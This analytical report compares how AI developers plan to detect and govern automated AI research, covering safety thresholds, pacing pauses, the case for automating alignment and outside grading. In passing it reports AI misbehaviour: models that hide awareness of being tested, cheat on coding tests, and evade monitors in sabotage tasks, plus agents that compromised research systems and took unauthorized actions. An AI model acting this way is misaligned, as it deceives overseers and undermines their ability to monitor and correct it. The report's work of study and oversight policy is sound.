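|---|---|---|
| Google, acceleration | It has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate | Security level 3, plus a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
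| Google, automation | It can "fully automate the work of any team" that improves AI capabilities at Google, at a similar cost | Security level 4, plus the same safety case |
| OpenAI, High | It helps as much as giving every researcher a very good "mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

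Google's security levels for protecting a model's weights against theft follow a scale from the research organization RAND. The levels are recommendations, and Google can use a lower one if, for example, its security matches what other companies apply to similar models.

The biggest difference is that OpenAI has to stop development when a model reaches the Critical level, while Google could go on training a model that had reached the automation threshold, because it requires a safety case only for release and high-risk internal use. Using that model to run Google's research would presumably count as high-risk, but Google does not say exactly what the term covers.

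METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. The lower of two thresholds in that 2025 version was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, which Anthropic judged partly by asking its own staff. At that threshold, the policy required stronger security and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals. The higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which required even stronger security.

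Amazon's 2025 framework has one threshold for automated AI research, which covers AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. Amazon applies the same tests and release promise to this threshold as to its others. DeepSeek and Alibaba had no public frameworks in the first half of 2026, and so no public threshold for automated research.

### Companies that measure their own speed

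When Google tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it has to allow for outsiders who might try harder than its testers. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, so it can use evidence about its own progress as well as tests of the model for the two research thresholds. Shah and Farquhar write that their team worked with Epoch AI on a single measure of capability mainly to get an indicator of acceleration.

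This is sensible, but Google doesn't say how much acceleration counts as substantial. If it found that its own models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate, METR's estimate for Anthropic, it could argue either that they had reached the threshold or that they hadn't.

OpenAI relies on five tests, in which models find bugs, write fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, improve an existing model within five hours, and solve problems from machine-learning competitions. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% (32 out of 41) on the bug-finding test, below the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

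Three days after publishing that result, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. The announcement is compatible with the result, because an intern who needs direction can do less than a very good mid-career engineer. By November OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that level.

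The new rating may have changed very little. Under the 2025 framework, the only safeguard specific to High self-improvement is High security, which GPT-6.2 Astra already needed because of its High rating for biological and chemical capabilities. OpenAI intends the threshold as a warning that, by the time a model reaches it, the company should have made significant progress on the large safety and security investments it will need at the Critical level. It doesn't say how large those investments should be.

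One of OpenAI's two tests for the Critical level could come too late. OpenAI's example is a new generation of models every four weeks, sustained for several months. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure, it would have produced about three generations by then, which would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. The other test, a superhuman research scientist, should give an earlier warning. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, objects that OpenAI hasn't explained how to recognize one.

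The same critique points out that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the report on GPT-5.5. Outside organizations had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities. The critique argues that a company with a huge commercial interest in continuing shouldn't certify for itself that it may continue. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of Google's policy, considers the latest version an improvement but similarly criticizes its reliance on internal judgement.

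An outside evaluator would need access to some of a company's most sensitive information, such as which research ideas came from AI and how much they helped. METR's work with Anthropic shows that some access is possible. Even with redactions, an outside check seems better than none, particularly for a threshold that depends on a company's private record of its own research speed.

### The case for using the ability anyway

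A company that promises to guard against automated AI research may still have reason to use it for safety. The argument has three premises: AI will become able to do this research whatever any one developer does, it can take over alignment tasks about as early as capability tasks, and developers can direct enough of the new labour to safety. If all three are true, a developer that refuses to use automated researchers loses their help with safety without avoiding the danger.

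There is a good case that automated research will arrive soon. Lermen cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research would need no human involvement by the end of 2028. But Clark's forecast is partly about what Anthropic and a few other companies will decide to do. The premise that automated research is coming soon is convincing for a single company, whose rivals could continue without it, but much weaker for the leading companies together.

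OpenAI doesn't treat rapid recursive self-improvement (RSI) as inevitable either. It lists the possible benefits for alignment, then adds that they "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue". Its promise to halt at Critical also makes sense only if it has a choice. Competition could limit that choice, and it could also weaken Google's security. Google writes that the whole field would need to adopt security level 4 for the AI systems most capable of AI research, and its policy lets it take competitors' weaker security into account.

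The premise about timing has more evidence against it, since capability research is easier to score. Lermen's example is SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems, on which the best public models' scores rose from around 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026.

Alignment scores can also mislead because a misaligned model can behave well whenever it recognizes a test. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model, detectors that read the model's internal activity found signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognized the test, but the model mentioned this in only about 1%. This is less of a problem for capability scores. Models do cheat on coding tests, as the figures from Bowkis and colleagues show, but someone will usually notice when the code doesn't work.

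Lermen goes further and argues that this undermines automated oversight itself. People would need a reliable, aligned AI to supervise the AIs doing the research, but producing one is one of the goals of alignment research. Google DeepMind's answer is to bootstrap from a weaker, aligned generation of AI. But this means that AI can help with capability research sooner than it can do alignment research that people can trust, because developers can use an untrustworthy model for capability research as long as the scores go up.

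Anthropic's agents improved scores for ten alignment failures, so AI can already automate some alignment work. The premise that alignment work can be automated about as early as capability work is reasonable for tasks like these, but much less convincing for deciding what a good score implies about a model that might recognize that it is being tested.

People must also be able to oversee the AI while it does the research. By OpenAI's measurements, GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but harder to monitor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

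OpenAI has no evidence that the model did this on its own initiative, and its other alignment tests also improved, so the smaller number of flags probably reflects better behaviour. But if later models become even harder to monitor, OpenAI will be less and less able to judge from a falling number of flags whether it can trust their research.

### Five times faster against three times faster

If AI speeds up both capability and safety research, but speeds up capability research more, developers could make up the difference by directing more AI labour to safety. Suppose a company has 80 people working on capabilities and 20 on safety, and divides its AI labour in the same proportions. If AI makes capability research five times as fast and safety research three times as fast, the company will do five years' worth of capability research in one year, at its earlier pace, but only three years'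 worth of safety research.

The AI labour for capabilities adds the output of 320 people, or four for each percentage point of the total. The AI labour for safety adds the output of 40 people, or two for each percentage point. If these rates stay the same and a share s of the AI labour goes to safety, the speeds compared with research without AI are

safety: (20 + 200s) / 20 = 1 + 10s

capabilities: (80 + 400(1 − s)) / 80 = 6 − 5s

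The speeds are equal when s is one third.

| Share of AI labour for safety | Safety research | Capability research |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 times as fast | 5 times as fast |
| 33% | 4.3 times as fast | 4.3 times as fast |
| 50% | 6 times as fast | 3.5 times as fast |

So safety needs a third of the AI labour instead of a fifth, which is its share of the people. This slows capability research modestly, but it is still more than four times as fast as it was without AI.

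This works only if extra AI labour continues to help. Suppose instead that a third of safety work requires people and AI already does the rest almost instantly, which limits safety research to three times its old speed. If capability research is running at five times its old speed, the company would have to hire 14 more safety researchers to keep up, or cut capability research's share of the AI labour from 80% to 40% to slow it to three times its old speed.

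The example also shows a gap in the thresholds. Making a new generation of models in a fifth of the time is a fivefold speedup, so a company that sustained it for several months would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. At fourfold speed it would not, even if its safety research hadn't sped up at all. Google's automation threshold likewise covers only teams that work on capabilities. Neither company has a threshold for safety research falling behind, although that is the main reason both give for worrying about fast progress.

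### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to slow one kind of research without speeding up another. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, the company shut down a service it used for training. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it used the time to secure and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that the largest planned training runs were still on hold,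 while smaller runs and product work continued.

On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and added restrictions specific to that model. The GPU allocation for Astra-class models then fell a further 59.2% in a week, while the allocation for other models rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction.

For a 17.2% rise in other models' allocation to offset 85% of a 59.2% fall in Astra's, the other models must have started with nearly three times Astra's allocation. Out of every 100 GPUs in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class models would have had about 25 and lost 15, while other models would have gained about 13. Total use therefore fell by only about 2%.

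OpenAI concludes that when a company restricts one use of compute, the compute will naturally move to other uses. This is plausible and fits what its researchers reported, but a single week is weak evidence. Some of the Astra runs may have ended because the safety tests were complete. OpenAI also doesn't break down what the other models' extra compute was for, so some of it may have gone to alignment research.

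The restrictions were still worthwhile because they limited work on the model that worried OpenAI most, and the models that received its compute were presumably less dangerous. But a rule that covers only the most capable model can reduce the danger from that model without slowing AI research much. To slow capability research as a whole, a company would have to limit the total compute for it or decide in advance where the freed compute should go.

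A general pause would also disrupt alignment research, because alignment researchers use the same models and computing clusters as everyone else. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first. This shows that a company can prioritize safety research, at least for a while. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the models it covers. AI does much of this monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert people.

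OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical also had its first real test over the summer, for cyberattacks rather than self-improvement, though the framework has the same rule for both. OpenAI restricted Astra on August 7, paused the work that didn't meet its new security requirements, and allowed the rest to continue. On September 3, after deciding that its new safeguards were sufficient, it released Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

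This is consistent with the rule, which lets development resume once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. But a halt for self-improvement could therefore also be partial and last only a few weeks, with OpenAI deciding when it ends. How the compute is used during those weeks could matter as much for alignment as the halt itself. The roughly 15% of GPUs that Astra lost in one week is slightly more than the 13 percentage points of AI labour that the invented company had to move to safety.

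## How specific the plans are

OpenAI promised a research intern by September 2026. Google DeepMind expects AI to do most safety work eventually. Six questions make statements like these easier to compare:

1. Which alignment tasks will AI do?
2. By what date?
3. How will anyone test whether it has succeeded?
4. What people, money or compute has the developer committed?
5. What result would make the developer stop?
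6. Who outside the organization checks all this?

A promise to build an automated alignment researcher by 2028 means little if the company doesn't say what the system has to do, because almost any useful system would then qualify.

A test that the developer sets for itself is better than nothing, but small choices can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a three-day task in one attempt. If the developer allows ten independent attempts and counts a task as done when any of them works, the success rate rises to about 65%. The developer could truthfully announce in either case that its agent handles tasks lasting several days, and it has an interest in choosing the second method.

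Tests that a developer sets for itself deserve more trust when it publishes enough detail for others to find their weaknesses. Anthropic's trial on ten alignment failures disqualified any training method that clearly damaged a model's general ability. Chen, Wen and Kirchner report in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, that all ten winning methods still made models worse at following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points for five of the failures. These methods passed the check because it used samples of only 200 to 300 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Outsiders can therefore see that the methods may have reduced general ability more than the headline result suggests.

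### Anthropic's plan as a yardstick

Anthropic wants to automate alignment research because it has far more promising ideas than people to work on them, according to Wen and colleagues. So far it has mostly given AI problems that a benchmark can score. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that raise the scores, and people refine the best methods. A possible next step is to have Claude align its own successors, which Anthropic makes dependent on Claude's research ability rather than on a date.

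The August 2026 study is the best evidence that the first stage works. Agents reduced all ten failures. Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, had written a paper on one of the failures, and got up to eight hours to develop a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general ability. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Unlike the agents, though, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas.

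Measurable failures are the easier case, and Chen and colleagues made them easier still by picking models that scored between 5% and 90% on the relevant benchmarks, so that there was a visible problem and room to fix it. A model that hid its goals well enough to pass every test would have scored too high to be included. Other failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure, so an agent has no score to improve.

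Some failures might also take much longer to measure. Each agent made roughly 30 attempts in at most 48 hours, which was possible because training a small model took only half an hour. If a failure appeared only after a model had worked on something for three days, 30 attempts in a row would take three months.

### The November decisions on pacing

Anthropic has been more exact about how it will slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. ABC News (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the delay will last longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by then. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz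 (2026) adds that Anthropic has paused some model launches and given outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Alignment researchers can use the model during that time, which gives them a short head start. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on the early version of Opus 4.8, so two weeks would be enough for five runs of that length.

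Because Anthropic gave numbers, outsiders could estimate how much delay its decisions would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since other research would continue. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up while AI took over that research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would cause a delay of about two months.

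These estimates depend on a very uncertain model, but they are at least specific enough for critics to dispute. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and compares the offer to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90.

A precise promise can still be hard to verify. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could settle the question more reliably if they can publish what they find.

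### Six answers from each developer

The table covers the plans, policies and research discussed so far. "Not stated" means they contain no answer, though a developer may have one internally. A dash means the question doesn't apply.

| Developer | Alignment tasks for AI | Date | Test of success | Resources | What would stop it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Helping people judge outputs, monitoring, later most safety research | Not stated | Comparison with an ideal overseer, whom nobody can observe | "Substantial" compute, no figure | Above its research thresholds, no release or high-risk internal use without a safety case | Not stated |
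| OpenAI | Whole research projects, including alignment | March 2028 | Its own measurements for the 2026 intern, not stated for 2028 | No current figure | Critical threshold halts development until it specifies safeguards | None for self-improvement in the GPT-5.5 report |
| Anthropic | Fixing measurable failures, perhaps later aligning successors | Not stated | Benchmarks, a hidden test and simulated audits | Costs of individual trials | Next pretraining run waits for better security and alignment | METR on research pace, embedded evaluators |
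| Meta | Catching prompt injection, auditing agents' reasoning | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for this work | Not stated |
| Microsoft | None stated | – | – | – | Pause if it can't reduce a model's risk enough | Outside experts may help test models |
| Amazon | None stated | – | – | – | No release above a critical threshold without safeguards | Not stated |
| xAI | "Scalable model oversight", not explained | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No rule linking thresholds to release in early 2026 | Not stated |
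| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Tencent, Z.ai | Judging answers during training (DeepSeek and Moonshot) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for this work | Partners tested the security of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| UK AISI | Possibly alignment research by contained systems | Not stated | A safety case, still incomplete | £27 million fund, shared with other research | – | Outside researchers work on the gaps |

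Only OpenAI gives a date, and it is for an AI researcher in general, not for alignment research. OpenAI's September report is detailed, and Fortune (2026) called it "unusually granular", but most of the detail covers what agents have already done. Much less of it covers what they should be able to do for alignment by 2028.

None of the companies gives a current budget for AI-assisted alignment. OpenAI's 2023 promise of 20% of its compute was the most specific commitment of this kind, but the team reportedly never got close to that amount. Anthropic's trial costs show that an experiment can be cheap, but not how many experiments the company will pay for. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet security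 criteria before it could return to its old job. The move didn't involve automated alignment research, but it is a good model for a commitment because it specified the people, the work and the condition for finishing.

The stopping rules cover what a developer should do when a model becomes dangerous or its safeguards fall short, but none of them defines what result would show that AI-assisted alignment itself isn't working. For example, a company could decide to stop relying on a judge model if it approves more than 1% of planted acts of sabotage. Without such a rule, a developer could keep using a failing method for a long time, especially if its models still did well on ordinary tests.

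The outside checks also mostly cover related subjects. METR looked at how fast Anthropic's research was moving, which is valuable but doesn't show whether the agents' conclusions about alignment were right.

### How outside experts grade the companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes the best-known independent grades in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts in AI safety and governance assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence and a company survey. They graded each company from A+ to F in each area they reviewed, and the overall grade is the average of the six area grades. The institute didn't grade Microsoft or Amazon.

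Existential safety is the area closest to AI-assisted alignment. It covers whether a company has a credible, detailed strategy for preventing catastrophe, how it monitors and controls its models internally, what safety research it publishes, and how it supports outside researchers.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
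|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F | F |

Existential safety was already the weakest area in December 2025. The Independent reported that no company scored above a D in it, and Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025) reported the institute's conclusion that none had a plan for safe superintelligence. Companies have since published longer safety frameworks, but the reviewers still find that some lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. They couldn't tell, for instance, which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its leaders' wishes.

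The overall grades depend little on alignment plans, because existential safety makes up only a sixth of each grade. If Google DeepMind raised its existential safety grade by two letters, from D to B, its overall score would rise by only a third of a point, from 2.01 to about 2.34, moving it from a C to a C+.

Even the existential safety grades are a rough guide. They don't separate AI-assisted alignment from other safety work, and the reviewers received their evidence on June 3, before Anthropic's August study, OpenAI's research intern and the recent decisions on pacing. The institute also acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with a poor strategy from one that keeps a good strategy private. The table of six answers has the same problem. The grades and the table therefore don't independently confirm each other, since companies that publish more do better in both.

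### Do public dates make things safer?

Lifland calls the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI "nebulous". More detail would answer that complaint, but some kinds of detail may not be good.

Dates let outsiders see when a company has missed a goal. When September 2026 arrived, people could ask whether OpenAI had its planned research intern, and the company responded with data that included some of its agents' weaknesses. Google DeepMind has set no deadline. Its shift towards aligning current Gemini models may well have been wise, but outsiders had no published target to judge it against.

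The argument against dates is that they could encourage a race. A rival that believes OpenAI will have an automated researcher by March 2028 has a reason to aim for 2027, and OpenAI's own staff have a reason to finish on time even if the safety work is late. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar argument about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic hopes to lead so that other companies copy its safety practices, but racing towards superintelligence also encourages them to race.

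Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that good practices spread too. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in those practices. If both claims are right, companies respond to whatever their competitors make public. Announcing a target for building a more capable AI researcher would then encourage others to build one sooner, while announcing a waiting period might pressure them to wait too.

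There is little evidence of how strongly a published date affects a company. OpenAI's 2028 target evidently didn't prevent a short pause in some of its training in the summer of 2026, and the company kept the target. The target could matter more in early 2028, when a delay would mean publicly missing it.

A minimum wait avoids this problem. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delay until at least January are both specific, but neither gives anyone a reason to hurry, since the company can take longer and still keep its promise. Developers could make the same kind of commitment for alignment work, for example by promising to test an automated researcher for at least a month before relying on its conclusions.

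Google DeepMind's flexible approach has an advantage, because a promise to use a particular technique can become harmful as researchers learn more. But companies have backed away from firmer promises too. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain danger levels. Because the pledges were public, reviewers could notice the change. Anthropic later delayed a training run anyway, so a weaker pledge doesn't always mean less caution.

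Developers could answer most of the six questions without giving a date. Google DeepMind could say how it will test amplified oversight, what result would make it stop relying on the method, and who will check, without telling competitors when it expects to have an automated researcher. The main drawback is that a fixed test can become too easy, or a model can learn to pass it.

Anthropic's study has a partial solution to this. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began, and nobody could edit the paper after the result was known. A developer could publish its pass mark in the same way and give the test questions only to an outside evaluator. If it later needed a different test, it could publish the change and the reason for it before running the new test.
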